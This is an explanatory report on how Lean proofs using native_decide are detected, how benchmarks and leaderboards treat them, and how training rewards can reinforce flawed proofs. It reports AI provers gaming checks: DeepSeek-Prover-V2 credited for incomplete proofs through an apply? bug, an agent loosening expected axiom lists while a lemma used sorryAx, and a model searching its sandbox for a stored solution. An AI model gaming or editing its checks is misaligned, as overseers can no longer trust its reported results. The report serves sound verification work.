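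nanoda can enforce an allowlist without asking Lean for a list. It reads an exported file that contains every declaration, so it sees each axiom directly and can compare the name with its own settings. Sebastian Ullrich recommended this option in a November 2025 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive to Riccardo Brasca, who was working on a kind of geometry that contradicts classical logic and had to be sure that nothing in his project used Classical.choice. nanoda has a separate setting for whether an axiom outside the list causes a hard error, and Mathlib's daily check leaves it off. This is probably because Lean's own library declares sorryAx, which then appears in the export even if no theorem uses it.

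`lake check` gives a similar overview of a project by printing the axioms that the exported code uses. When Artificial Wasteland tried it on a project with a single theorem that needs no axioms, the command printed all three standard ones, because the list also covers Lean's core library. A native axiom anywhere in the project should stand out, but the list wouldn't show which theorem depends on it.

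### Comparator and AXLE

Lean's developers recommend Comparator for cases such as competitions with large prizes. It compares two files, a challenge and a solution. Someone the reader trusts writes the challenge, which contains the theorem statements with sorry in place of each proof. The author submits the solution, which contains the same theorems with their proofs. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, so that malicious code in it can't interfere with the computer, and exports the result. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the statements and all the definitions they depend on match the challenge, that the proofs use only permitted axioms, and that every chosen kernel accepts the proofs.

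The sample configuration on Reservoir, Lean's package registry, permits exactly the three standard axioms, so comparator would reject any native_decide proof under it. Before 4.29.0 comparator couldn't check such a proof at all. Now the list of permitted axioms keeps these proofs out, so anyone who reports that a proof passed comparator should also give that list. The sample leaves nanoda off, but Lean's manual says to use `--paranoid` whenever the author may be malicious. The extra kernels make little difference for native_decide, though.

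Comparator is the most thorough of these tools, but it takes the most work to set up because somebody has to write the challenge. It can't check whether the challenge states the intended theorem. It also depends on its sandbox and its code for matching statements. lean-eval, a leaderboard on Lean's website, uses it to check submissions automatically.

AXLE, the Axiom Lean Engine, is an online service run by the AI company Axiom Math, and its verify_proof tool judges submitted proofs. This suits developers who have many proofs to check and don't want to maintain Lean themselves. Axiom Math's *Axiom Lean Engine* announced new options for verify_proof in October 2026, for "faster, simpler, or more permissive usage". A statement that verify_proof accepted a proof is therefore incomplete without the options and the permitted axioms. Axiom Math also updates the service every week, so a developer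 who wants comparable results over several months should record the version too. A reader who doesn't want to rely on the company's result needs to check the proof again with a tool they can run themselves.

### When the axiom list is incomplete

An allowlist that works inside Lean depends on the code that collects the axioms. This code isn't part of the kernel, and it has had faults. After GasStationManager recommended SafeVerify in Wieser's thread, Thomas Zhu pointed out that the tool gets its list of axioms from a Lean function called CollectAxioms.collect. Another thread had just shown that this function could miss a sorry. It returned an empty list for an unfinished proof, so SafeVerify would have treated that proof as free of axioms. GasStationManager didn't know whether the fault was in the function or elsewhere.

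A related fault, which Seulkee Baek reported as issue 15226, was still open in October 2026. `#print axioms` can leave out axioms that a theorem depends on through an inductive type imported from another file. An inductive type is a data type defined by listing its constructors, the ways to build its values. The issue's title points to the cause, a placeholder that Lean uses while it is still collecting the type's axioms, presumably to avoid looping endlessly between the type and its constructors. The placeholder can end up in the stored results that other files read, and the missing axioms then never appear. Baek stresses that this makes the list incomplete but doesn't affect the soundness of the kernel.

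The bug could hide a native_decide proof if the native axiom were part of a data type's definition. For example, a type might mention the 500th entry of a table, with a proof by native_decide that the table is long enough. If a theorem in another file used this type, `#print axioms` might show only the standard axioms. This is unlikely to happen by accident in an answer to an olympiad problem, since such answers usually fit in one file and define few types, if any. An accident is easier to imagine in a large AI-written project with hundreds of files, and a prover rewarded for passing the check could find the bug by trial and error.

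Baek solved this with a script that ignores the stored lists. It starts from all 102,116 constants in the library, follows every reference, and fails if it reaches any axiom other than the standard three. It visited 128,938 constants and found no other axioms. This took under seven minutes on a ten-core machine, whereas compiling the library from source took 73, so anyone who can build such a project can probably run the check too. The script covers only what the library imports, which leaves out a module containing one result about a hash function. Baek says the evidence for that result is still the output of `#print axioms`.

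nanoda shouldn't have this problem, because it is a separate program that reads the exported declarations itself. For a proof whose author might gain from hiding an axiom, a kernel with its own allowlist is safer than any check that relies on Lean's stored lists.

### Four questions about "checked in Lean"

Outsiders usually see none of this and read only that a theorem is correct because someone checked it in Lean. In a November 2026 Xena post, Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask before believing such a claim, especially if an AI wrote the code. His main example was OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with Lean code. He had no reason to expect the code to fail, but nobody had yet tested all of it systematically.

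The questions are whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's official kernel. Each can matter in practice. Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

A native_decide proof can pass three of these tests. Its statement can be right, the code compiles, and it doesn't exploit a kernel bug, since the kernel is supposed to accept axioms. Only the third test can detect it, and only if the person applying the test looks at the axioms. Artificial Wasteland applied the third test this way when it ran all four on its own 26 Lean files, checking for sorry, custom axioms and native evaluation.

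Few readers will be able to answer even the second question for the largest projects. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He said he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

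## What AI provers have submitted and how leaderboards count it

Developers usually report an AI prover's score as the share of a benchmark's problems for which Lean accepted a proof. The score doesn't show how many of those proofs depend on compiled code, but if the developers publish the proofs, anyone can compile them and list their axioms to find out.

### Eleven Kimina proofs

*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, 2026) audited every proof that the developers of three leading provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover-72B and Goedel-Prover-V2, had released. The proofs were for miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems split equally into a test set and a validation set. The ProofGate Python package inspects the axioms behind each compiled theorem, searches for banned tactics, tests the negation of the statement for counterexamples, and scores how well the Lean statement matches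 the original problem. Because new versions of Mathlib often break old proofs, the audit compiled each prover's proofs against the version its developers had specified.

The axiom check had a strict standard and a looser one that also accepted the axioms for trusting the compiler. All 635 available proofs passed the looser standard, and none contained sorry. All 438 DeepSeek proofs also passed the strict standard, but only 186 of Kimina's 197 did. The eleven that failed were the only proofs that used native_decide.

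According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), the miniF2F test set has 244 problems, so Kimina's 197 proofs give it a score of 80.7%. Without the eleven that use native_decide, the score falls to 76.2%, a loss of 4.5 percentage points. Kimina could lose at most this much under a rule against native_decide, because it might find other proofs of the same problems, and some of the calls may be easy to replace. DeepSeek's proofs cover 89.8% of the test and validation problems together without any compiled code, so a prover can do very well on miniF2F without native_decide.

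The files that Goedel-Prover-V2's developers released as miniF2F proofs had no proofs to check, only the benchmark's own statements with sorry in place of each proof. Yang and colleagues note that the accompanying paper doesn't say so. Other researchers can still run the model and check its output. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports running `#print axioms` on every compiled proof from three provers on four benchmarks. No proof from the smaller Goedel and Kimina models depended on sorryAx. But a proof without sorryAx could still depend on the compiler. The experiment used Lean 4.15.0, where `#print axioms` lists Lean.ofReduceBool, not sorryAx, for a native_decide proof.

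Mismatches between Lean statements and the informal problems they formalize are probably a bigger reason to doubt a miniF2F score than compiled code is. ProofGate's automatic comparison found such mismatches in 15.2% of the DeepSeek test items. This measure is rough, though it came within 1.2 percentage points of a rate based on expert judgements. None of DeepSeek's proofs used native_decide, so a rule against the tactic would not have changed its score.

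### Harmonic's olympiad proofs

Harmonic published its proofs of the 2025 olympiad problems on 28 July 2025. The next morning, in Meiburg's thread, Martin Dvořák asked whether people should care that the proof of problem 3 and both proofs of problem 4 used Lean.ofReduceBool. Aristotle had solved five of the six problems, but problems 3 and 4 don't count under Joseph Myers's strict standard, which leaves it with formal solutions to three.

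Kim Morrison had reviewed the calls that morning and found them correct, but also wished that AI-generated proofs would not use native_decide. The runtime errors Morrison noticed in two of the calls came from how Harmonic had stated problem 4. In that problem, each term of a sequence is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the term before. Harmonic's statement took these divisors from a list with the operation `[i]!`, which fetches the element at position i. If the list is too short, the compiled program reports an error and continues with a default value, which is 0 for natural numbers.

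Lean's logic uses the same default value, so the compiled code and the definition agree and the theorem is still true. Myers had avoided the problem in his own Lean statement by taking the first few elements of the list and summing them. He had never considered that anyone would use an unsafe operation like `[i]!` in a problem statement. Bhavik Mehta agreed that the operation caused the errors, but added that they appeared only because native_decide ran it. He thought a proof without compiled code would probably use a library lemma about what `[i]!` returns, and so produce no errors.

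Mehta found two other faults in Harmonic's repository. The theorems in the statement files didn't match those in the solution files, and running the usual build command from the project's main directory didn't check any of the olympiad solutions. These faults don't make the proofs wrong, but someone who relied on a successful build would have missed both the faults and the native_decide calls.

The olympiad had no official AI competition, as Tudor Achim pointed out while defending native_decide, so nobody had the authority to rule on whether the three proofs counted.

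### What the leaderboards require

Benchmarks with a public ranking could settle this with a published rule, but few of them have a clear one. Tsoukalas (2024), in *PutnamBench*, announced a benchmark of problems from the Putnam competition for university students, along with a leaderboard. Lean's own leaderboard, lean-eval, covers harder problems. SAIR Foundation's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* is a competition based on the Equational Theories project. Their rules, and those for miniF2F, compare as follows:

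| Benchmark | What checks the proofs | Is native_decide allowed? | Published rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | Each developer's own program | Depends on the developer | None for the benchmark as a whole |
| PutnamBench | The organisers' or entrant's evaluation | Unclear | None found |
| lean-eval | Comparator | Almost certainly not | Comparator decides; native_decide is not named |
| SAIR challenge, Stage 2 | The foundation's own Lean judge | Unclear | Some axioms are banned, but the instructions don't list them |

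miniF2F has no single rule partly because it has no single version. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe several widely used variants, some with 485 problems instead of 488, and found that papers often don't specify which one they used. The differences can affect how useful computation is. In one problem, a new operation is defined by a * b = aᵇ + bᵃ, and the task is to show that 2 * 6 = 100. An older version asks for a proof about any function that satisfies this rule, so a prover has to apply the rule before it can calculate. Harmonic's version asks only for a proof that 2⁶ + 6² = 100, which decide or native_decide can settle immediately.

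PutnamBench's organisers did set rules about other shortcuts. Many Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, and Adam Topaz showed that a prover allowed to choose the answer could repeat the question as its answer. The organisers explained that in their own tests they filled in the correct answer beforehand. But their thread, which runs to May 2025, contains no rule about native_decide and no list of permitted axioms. In March 2025 the leading prover had solved 8 of 657 problems and the next two had solved 7 each, so one disputed proof could have decided first place.

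The organisers also planned to leave proofs out of the benchmark so that models would not see them in training. This is a good reason, but leaving them out makes an outside audit harder unless entrants publish their proofs elsewhere.

lean-eval is much stricter. According to Lean Eval, a problem counts as solved if and only if comparator accepts the solution. Its instructions don't name native_decide, but entrants may not change comparator's settings, which include the list of permitted axioms. The tools run on a version of Lean newer than 4.29.0, so the organisers would have to permit each native axiom by name in advance for a native_decide proof to pass.

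Entrants can't get around the settings by editing their own copy either, because LeanEval takes only the submission files from one exact version of their project and adds them to a clean copy of the problem. Under the submission process that opened in September 2026, entrants can choose to have their accepted proofs published after two months. They can also keep proofs from a private project secret. The leaderboard then shows the result and marks the solution as withheld. Readers know that comparator checked the proof, but they have to trust its result.

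These restrictions haven't kept scores low. Lean lists Axiom Math's Axiom Prover in first place with 264 solved problems. When the benchmark opened, its organisers hoped that publicly available models would be unable to solve most of the problems.

The SAIR challenge is better suited to native_decide, because about half of its practice problems need a counterexample that a computer can check case by case. Each problem gives two equations about an operation ◇ and asks whether the first implies the second. A contestant can disprove the implication with a finite table for ◇ that satisfies the first equation and violates the second. One of the sample equations has six variables, so checking it on a set of five elements takes 5⁶, or 15,625, cases.

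SAIR Foundation supplies its own tactic for this job, `decideFin!`, and allows 300 seconds per proof. Its judge rejects proofs with "banned axioms/dependencies", and the organisers test it against 79 cases that include attempts to smuggle in axioms. The published list of banned words includes `sorry`, `admit` and several ways to run extra code, but not `native_decide`. The axiom check may well reject `native_decide` anyway, but contestants would have to read the judge's code or test it to be sure. A test would be easy, because the judge runs the same way on their own computers as in the official evaluation.

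### What "Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking" recommends

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman looked for faults in five Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. Most of the faults they found were in the problem statements, but they also reviewed how benchmarks accept proofs. They advise organisers to disallow native_decide or "carefully restrict its use".

A careful restriction would be hard to write, since banning `implemented_by` alone isn't enough. The paper's more general advice is easier to follow. It recommends that organisers use versions of Lean with known bugs fixed, inspect the output of `#print axioms`, state which tactics they allow, and keep the exact proof that earned each point. It also recommends comparator as an important step, though not a complete solution. The paper is already out of date in one detail, because Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention only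 `Lean.ofReduceBool` and not the native axioms that replaced it.

The researchers also want organisers to keep axioms out of the problem files, since a prover could cite one instead of proving anything. Their automatic checks flagged 199 unsound axioms in ProverBench, a benchmark of 325 problems. For statements without a proof, they recommend the keyword `proof_wanted` instead of `sorry`, because it keeps later proofs from citing the unproved statement. They add that `proof_wanted` also prevents the use of `native_decide`, since it never constructs a proof. This applies only to the problem file. A prover eventually has to submit a real proof, and the organiser still has to check its axioms.

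### The axiom lists of the large 2026 proofs

The largest AI proofs of 2026 meet the strict standard. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* states that the finished proof uses only the three standard axioms, and that a comparator matched the theorem's statement to Mathlib's. A team of Claude agents wrote the proof in eleven days. According to Anthropic, people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no Lean except the theorem's one-line statement.

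Outsiders have examined the Riemann hypothesis proof in more detail. On the day Levent Alpöge released it, Sutherland (2026), a mathematician at MIT, reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof's five main theorems depend only on the standard axioms. The checks, which Sutherland ran with Claude Code, also showed that the whole environment contained just 15 axioms, all from Lean's core library.

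The second result excludes more than the first. Each native axiom belongs to the file where the tactic ran, so a successful native_decide call in any of the 175,187 files, or in the parts of Mathlib they import, would have added an axiom from outside the core. The proof therefore doesn't use native_decide even in places the main theorems don't depend on. This also covers part of what Gonzalez's search of Mathlib left unchecked, because that search looked only for the old axiom names.

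The result matters because the proof was built with Lean 4.33.1, which still had the string bug that let Trail of Bits "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. For that proof, `#print axioms` listed the three standard axioms and a fourth, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`. A false proof of the Riemann hypothesis could have taken a few lines in Lean 4.33.1, but `#print axioms` would have listed a similar axiom.

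Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, checked the axioms without using the stored axiom lists, so the fault that can make `#print axioms` leave out an axiom would not affect the check. Schiller compiled the proof from source, which took just over 52 hours on a 20-core machine, then followed every reference from the main theorem. Two separately written programs each reached the same 1,478,219 definitions, theorems and other constants, and the only axioms they reached were the three standard ones.

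Schiller also searched all the source files for words that could indicate a way around the kernel. `native_decide`, `implemented_by`, `extern` and `ofReduceBool` never appear. The search didn't include `bv_decide` or `decide +native`, so it couldn't rule out compiled code on its own, but the axiom checks cover both.

The audit was a response to a critic, Nielsen, who had noticed that a geometric condition used in the proof was defined as True and concluded that the proof was empty. Schiller agreed about the definition but not that it made the proof empty. A proof can contain a trivial step and still be valid, as long as the kernel has checked that the theorem follows. A native axiom is different because it lets a step through without the kernel checking it.

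The day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof. By then dozens of people had compiled the proof and obtained the same exported file, which several independent checkers accepted. The proof contained no native axioms, so those checks covered every step.

The proofs of both theorems depend mainly on ideas, so they don't show that provers can do without native_decide when a proof needs a lot of calculation. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) is a better example. A number is powerful if the square of each of its prime factors also divides it, and the conjecture says that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful. The proof reduces the problem below 10¹⁴ to seven candidates. The first is 25, 26 and 27, which fails because 26 is divisible by 2 but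 not by 4. The project forbids native_decide, so the kernel evaluates the calculations. An automatic check rejects anything with "_native" in its name and any axiom outside the standard three.

### Has a prover proved something false this way?

No AI prover is publicly known to have used native_decide to prove a false statement in a benchmark or a published mathematical result. The known proofs of False through compiled code came from people looking for faults, sometimes with help from an AI model.

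A `native_decide` call is legitimate if the decision procedure, as Lean's logic defines it, would also return true. If the compiled code returns true but the definition gives false, the call exploits a fault, whether or not the model was trying to cheat. Checking that the final theorem is true can't distinguish these cases, because a prover could use a false step to "prove" a true olympiad problem. Someone has to examine the individual computation, as Morrison did for Harmonic, or prove the same step without compiled code.

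Harmonic's calls were legitimate by this test. The audit shows that Kimina's eleven proofs depend on the compiler, but not whether the computations were right. They probably were, since GasStationManager mostly saw provers use native_decide for small calculations, where the known faults are unlikely to matter.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran a small experiment that incidentally tests for exploits. They gave DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B 20 benchmark problems whose statements were unprovable because of mistakes. Neither model solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, DeepSeek solved three and Kimina two. A model that had learned a reliable way to prove false statements should have solved some of the original problems. But the experiment covered only two small models and 20 problems, and it provides no evidence about native_decide if the evaluation rejected the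 tactic.

AI systems have got past checks in other ways. A different Lean bug, in the `apply?` tactic, let DeepSeek-Prover-V2 receive credit for incomplete proofs. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a more direct case, from an AI project to formalize part of a result in quantum complexity theory. Each build compared the axioms of selected theorems with an expected list and stopped if they differed. One agent relaxed the expected lists while a helper lemma still depended on `sorryAx`. An audit found this fourteen minutes later, and a further change restored the lists and proved the lemma.

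This was the only recorded time that an agent in the project loosened the axiom check. The change didn't involve compiled code, but an agent that can edit the list of expected axioms could add a native axiom the same way. lean-eval prevents this by not letting entrants change its settings.

The public record may also leave out the most relevant cases, because outsiders can examine only the proofs that a prover's developers release, not all those it writes during training. Achim said in 2025 that Harmonic occasionally found correctness problems with native_decide, reported them to Lean's developers and changed Aristotle to avoid them. He didn't say whether Aristotle had proved anything false before the company noticed the problems.

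## How training pipelines treat native_decide

Training reinforces whatever the check accepts, so a prover can learn to routinely exploit a fault in native_decide that an honest user will probably never encounter. How quickly this happens depends on how developers turn Lean's results into rewards.

### How a rare flaw earns a large reward

Developers often train provers on groups of attempts at the same problem. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) builds on a method in which the model writes a group of proofs, Lean returns a reward for each, and the training program subtracts the group's average from each reward. A failure therefore counts heavily against the model on an easy problem, where the average is high, and a success counts heavily in its favour on a hard one. The standard version, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), also divides by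 the group's standard deviation. The result, the attempt's normalised advantage, sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that attempt.

Here is an illustration with invented probabilities. Suppose that a flaw in the check lets through one kind of bad proof, and that the model writes such a proof with probability p in each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that a group of G attempts contains at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ:

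| Chance per attempt (p) | Group of 8 | Group of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 27.5% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 96.6% |

Now suppose that the problem is too hard for the model, so the flawed proof is the group's only success. One reward is 1 and the others are 0. The mean is 1/G and the standard deviation is √(G − 1)/G, so the flawed proof's advantage is

(1 − 1/G) ÷ (√(G − 1)/G) = √(G − 1).

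This comes to 2.65 for a group of 8 and 5.57 for a group of 32. When half the group succeeds, each success has an advantage of only 1. Training therefore reinforces the flawed proof most strongly on problems that the model can't otherwise solve. Some of these will be false statements, which get into training sets through mistakes in formalization, and any accepted proof of a false statement is flawed.

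If k attempts succeed instead of one, each successful attempt has an advantage of √((G − k)/k). This advantage shrinks as more attempts use the flawed route, and it reaches zero once they all do, because their rewards are then equal. At that point, the reward gives the model no incentive to stop using that route.

How much more common the flawed route becomes depends on the learning rate and any limits the training program puts on each update, as well as on the advantage, so an advantage of 5.57 doesn't make the route 5.57 times as common. The illustration is also very sensitive to p. If an exploit takes ten unusual steps in the right order, the model may never write it, and then training can't reinforce it. But p can rise without any deliberate exploit. A model that has learned to call native_decide often will call it on more functions, so it has more chances to hit one whose compiled code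 is wrong.

*Leanabell-Prover* (2025) reports training with groups of 32 proofs, in which a proof earned its reward if Lean accepted all of it. The developers trained only on problems for which Lean had accepted between 2 and 16 of 32 attempts. This filter removes problems with a single success, and therefore many of the rarest flaws, at least at the start of training. A false statement would still qualify if Lean had accepted two bad proofs of it.

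An experiment outside mathematics suggests that the danger is real. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately weakened checkers, while an exact checker scored the same attempts without affecting the training. In every repetition, the model trained with one over-lenient checker earned a lower true reward than a control trained on the exact reward, and the difference was significant in most repetitions. The model exploited another over-lenient checker even more.

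Lean developers could run a similar experiment on native_decide. They would reward every proof Lean accepts and separately record whether the kernel or another proof confirms each native computation. An axiom check alone wouldn't be enough, since it would count how often the model uses the tactic but not how often the computed answer is wrong.

### The apply? episode

The best evidence that training on Lean exposes flaws in the checks comes from DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Jiang (2025) opened a forum thread, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, about the model's record score on PutnamBench. Less than a day later, Wang Jingting noticed that both proofs in the appendix of DeepSeek's report relied on the `apply?` tactic and otherwise proved nothing of substance.

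`apply?` searches the library for a theorem that fits the goal. If it finds none that closes the goal, it lists suggestions and fills the gap with `sorry`, normally with a warning. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, explained that when a proof combined `apply?` with a jump to a higher level of types, Lean 4.9.0 gave no warning, didn't store the theorem and never sent it to the kernel. DeepSeek's team had apparently relied on Lean's messages alone, so the attempt looked like a success. Rute counted at least three such proofs, one for miniF2F and two from the smaller model for Putnam problems. He was also suspicious because the team had described a trick with `Cardinal.toNat` as common in the smaller model, and that function causes this kind of jump.

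The step that `apply?` covered up in the miniF2F proof was probably false. The intended step was the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, by which the average of m nonnegative numbers is at least the m-th root of their product. In GasStationManager's thread on training pipelines, Thomas Zhu pointed out that the model had written the exponent 1/m with whole-number division, which rounds down. For m = 2 the exponent is then 0 and the right-hand side is 1, so the step is true only if any two nonnegative numbers have an average of at least 1. Two days later GasStationManager called the step true, presumably meaning the intended inequality. Because the final theorem is true, checking the theorem alone would not have exposed the problem.

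The episode is only indirect evidence about native_decide. The `apply?` exploit relied on a bug in Lean's front end that kept the proof from reaching the kernel, whereas native_decide gives the kernel an axiom by design. A false statement gets through with native_decide only if the compiled code also disagrees with the definition. Such a disagreement is much harder for a model to find by chance. Zhu pointed out in Jiang's thread that a model can discover the `apply?` trick by writing `apply?` once, but most of the known native_decide exploits need a particular function and an odd input.

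Rute was surprised that DeepSeek's model didn't use `apply?` more, since the tactic could in principle "solve" everything. Leni Aniva guessed that the developers had not trained the model long enough for it to settle on one method. Nobody outside DeepSeek could tell whether reinforcement learning had taught the model the `apply?` trick or had just failed to remove it.

Max's post about a bet, *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, raises the possibility that something similar has already happened with the kernel. Max noted that outsiders can't tell whether people at OpenAI were looking for all the soundness bugs they reported or found some by accident. This is speculation, though it would fit the arithmetic above.

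### What else the reward can teach

Rewarding native_decide can teach a prover to write false proofs, and it could have two other effects even if the compiler never made a mistake.

Provers can get into the habit of using brute-force computation where an argument would do. A problem in the benchmark CombiBench asks how many three-element subsets of the numbers from 1 to 20 contain no two consecutive numbers. The answer is 816. *ProofEvolve* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) ran several models on this benchmark, and GLM-5.1 proved the answer by raising a recursion limit to a million and calling decide. The kernel then went through all 1,140 three-element subsets and counted those with no consecutive numbers.

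A mathematician would more likely subtract 1 from the middle number and 2 from the largest, which turns each good subset into a three-element subset of the numbers from 1 to 18. There are 18 × 17 × 16 ÷ 6 = 816 of those. This argument still works if 20 is replaced by a billion, or by an unspecified n. But a proof-checking reward is the same for both proofs, and the enumeration is one line long, so training favours enumeration wherever it works.

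GLM-5.1 used the kernel here, so an axiom allowlist would have accepted the proof. Refusing native_decide only lowers the problem size at which brute force stops working. If a problem is too large for the kernel but small enough for compiled code, the rule on native_decide determines whether the prover has to find an argument.

No published experiment seems to have measured this effect. DeepSeek's check would apparently have accepted native_decide, yet none of the team's published miniF2F proofs uses it, while some of Kimina's do. A permissive check evidently isn't enough to create the habit, unless DeepSeek also filtered the tactic out some other way. Enumeration isn't always a bad habit, either. If a problem asks for one finite count, counting is a good proof, and a prover should know when to calculate. The habit is more of a drawback for developers who use competition problems as practice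 for theorems about infinitely many cases.

The other effect is that people can't reuse the proofs as freely. As in Mathlib, a native axiom in a shared lemma would spread to every proof that cites it. All 158 lemmas in ProofEvolve's library, which are available for any problem, avoid this by using only the standard axioms. Developers who train on each other's proofs face the same difficulty, because a developer with a strict rule has to filter what a more permissive one has released. People who download the model also have to counteract what it learned in training if they want proofs that Mathlib or lean-eval will accept.

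### Four rules for the reward

The simplest rule gives full reward to any proof that Lean accepts, even if it uses native_decide. It requires no extra software and gives the prover more successes to learn from early in training.

A developer might try a compromise, such as giving half the reward to a proof that uses native_decide. In GRPO, this has no effect when that proof is the group's only success, which is the case where it matters most. Cutting the reward from 1 to 0.5 also halves the group's mean and standard deviation, so the proof's advantage is still √(G − 1). The discount makes a difference only when another attempt in the same group earns the full reward.

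Developers can also forbid the tactic by searching the text of each attempt, but gaps in the search do more harm in training than elsewhere. Once native_decide earns no reward, an attempt that spells it in a way the search misses may be the only success in its group, and the calculation for a rare flaw then applies to that spelling. Rute concluded from Carneiro's random-byte example, which reached compiled code without naming the tactic, that banning particular tactics by pattern matching is the wrong approach.

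An axiom allowlist in the reward avoids this, since the spelling makes no difference. If every accepted proof in a group uses native_decide, the whole group scores 0 and all the advantages are 0, so the model gets no training signal from that problem, rather than a misleading one. But the check must reject a proof when the check itself fails. For DeepSeek's faulty proofs, `#print axioms` would have returned an error because the theorem didn't exist, and a script that only looked for forbidden names in the output would have accepted the proofs.

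The last option is to let the prover run native_decide while it searches but to reject finished proofs that contain it, much as Rute proposed for human users in Voss's thread. In training, the reward would depend only on the finished proof, so the prover would have to learn to replace every native_decide step. A proof with even one left would get no reward.

### What the documented systems do

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows the last rule. Researchers at Meta and several universities released the system, also called h1, in October 2026. It keeps an existing language model working on a Lean proof until a checker accepts the proof or the budget runs out. The model's instructions allow native_decide as "computational evidence during exploration" but state that the checker, SafeVerify, will reject a final proof that depends on it. The final proof may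 use only the three standard axioms.

After a rejected submission, a language model with separate instructions summarizes the attempt for the next round. Its instructions treat a native_decide proof presented as finished as a form of cheating, like `sorry` and new axioms. The summary must record that the approach gave no valid proof and must not recommend it. Moalla and colleagues wrote some of their instructions in response to behaviour they had seen, such as a model using Lean to search the sandbox's files for a stored solution. Their list of observed failures doesn't mention native_decide.

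h1 doesn't train the model. A rejected proof costs another round of work, but the model's weights stay the same, so the amplification in the illustration can't occur. Someone who later trained a model on h1's accepted proofs would start with a collection free of native axioms.

ProofEvolve also doesn't update the model's weights, but Ye and colleagues filtered a collection of proofs in a way that would suit training. They took statements from Lean Workbook, a large set of formalized problems, and proofs released by the developers of the original Goedel-Prover. Lean rechecked each proof in a fresh process with a 300-second limit. They rejected proofs that used native_decide or any axiom outside the standard three, which left 20,554 pairs of statement and proof. They don't report how many proofs they rejected for using native_decide.

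They then removed duplicates, which left 10,968 theorems, and set 1,000 aside for testing. A Qwen model tried to prove the rest, and its 5,546 accepted proofs served as worked examples for new problems. With eight relevant examples in the prompt, the model solved 53.4% of the test problems that remained after a further screening, compared with 49.5% without examples. Eight random examples made almost no difference. The filter therefore matters even though nobody trains on these proofs, because a model that adapts the methods it is shown could copy native_decide from the prompt.

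The evidence about the other well-known provers is thinner and concerns what they accept in general more than native_decide in particular:

- **Kimina.** Some of the published proofs use native_decide, so the developers' check on those proofs must have let it through. Justin Asher called this "somewhat common in the Kimina models". In May 2025 a member of the team posted a result from the Kimina Lean Server, the program that checks proofs for these models. It had one field for errors and two for whether the proof was valid with or without `sorry`, but none for axioms. That makes it likely, though not certain, that training rewarded native_decide. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* used the same server as the source of its reward.
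- **Goedel-Prover-V2.** Davis (2025), in *Discussion*, asked about the model when it came out, and Shange Tang of the development team explained how they score it. The prover gets 32 tries at a theorem, each with up to two rounds of correction, and the theorem counts as solved if Lean verifies any of them. Nobody in the discussion mentioned native_decide, and Tang's description fits either rule.
- **Seed-Prover.** Moalla and colleagues list version 1.5 among the provers trained to use tools while they work on a proof. This doesn't settle which axioms its reward allows.
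- **AlphaProof.** According to Ye and colleagues, Google DeepMind's prover trains on its own proofs after the kernel has checked them. Kernel checking alone doesn't exclude native_decide. AlphaProof also adapts to a difficult problem while it is working on it, so any flaw in its check could be reinforced within a single problem.

By December 2025, GasStationManager was listing the general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.5, along with the specialized provers Aristotle and Kimina, among the AIs known to produce native_decide proofs.

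### How strict the check in the training loop should be

GasStationManager opened the discussion of more robust training in May 2025 by assuming that every proof checker will have bugs and that developers should plan for them. Rute questioned this assumption, arguing that a model has very little to exploit if its reward depends only on a small amount of code that experts have inspected. He also suggested rechecking proofs in other logics and formally verifying the kernel. The kernel bugs of summer 2026 support GasStationManager's assumption, though developers have since taken up Rute's suggestion to formally verify the kernel.

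Rute and GasStationManager also differed on how strict the check inside the training loop should be. Rute proposed a fast check for training and a rigorous one for published results. Developers would periodically run the rigorous check on training proofs to find out what the fast one was missing. GasStationManager had earlier advised laboratories to put "the safest possible proof checking" into training itself. He accepted that this would slow training, but thought it better than trying to repair a model after using a lot of computing power to train it.

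I think GasStationManager's advice is right for native_decide, whatever one decides about slower checks. Listing a theorem's axioms should take little time compared with compiling its proof, and Rute expected even a naive tool for checking axioms and statements to be fast. Developers could save slower checks, such as running several kernels, for a sample of proofs. If they run a strict check only at the end, they can discover that their prover has learned to depend on compiled code only after they have paid for the training.

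GasStationManager also suggested adding a second language model to the pipeline to judge the Lean proofs that the first one writes. The judge would use ordinary reasoning, without access to Lean. Its reward would follow a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster does best by reporting its honest probability. Proofs that Lean accepted but the judge doubted would then deserve a closer look.

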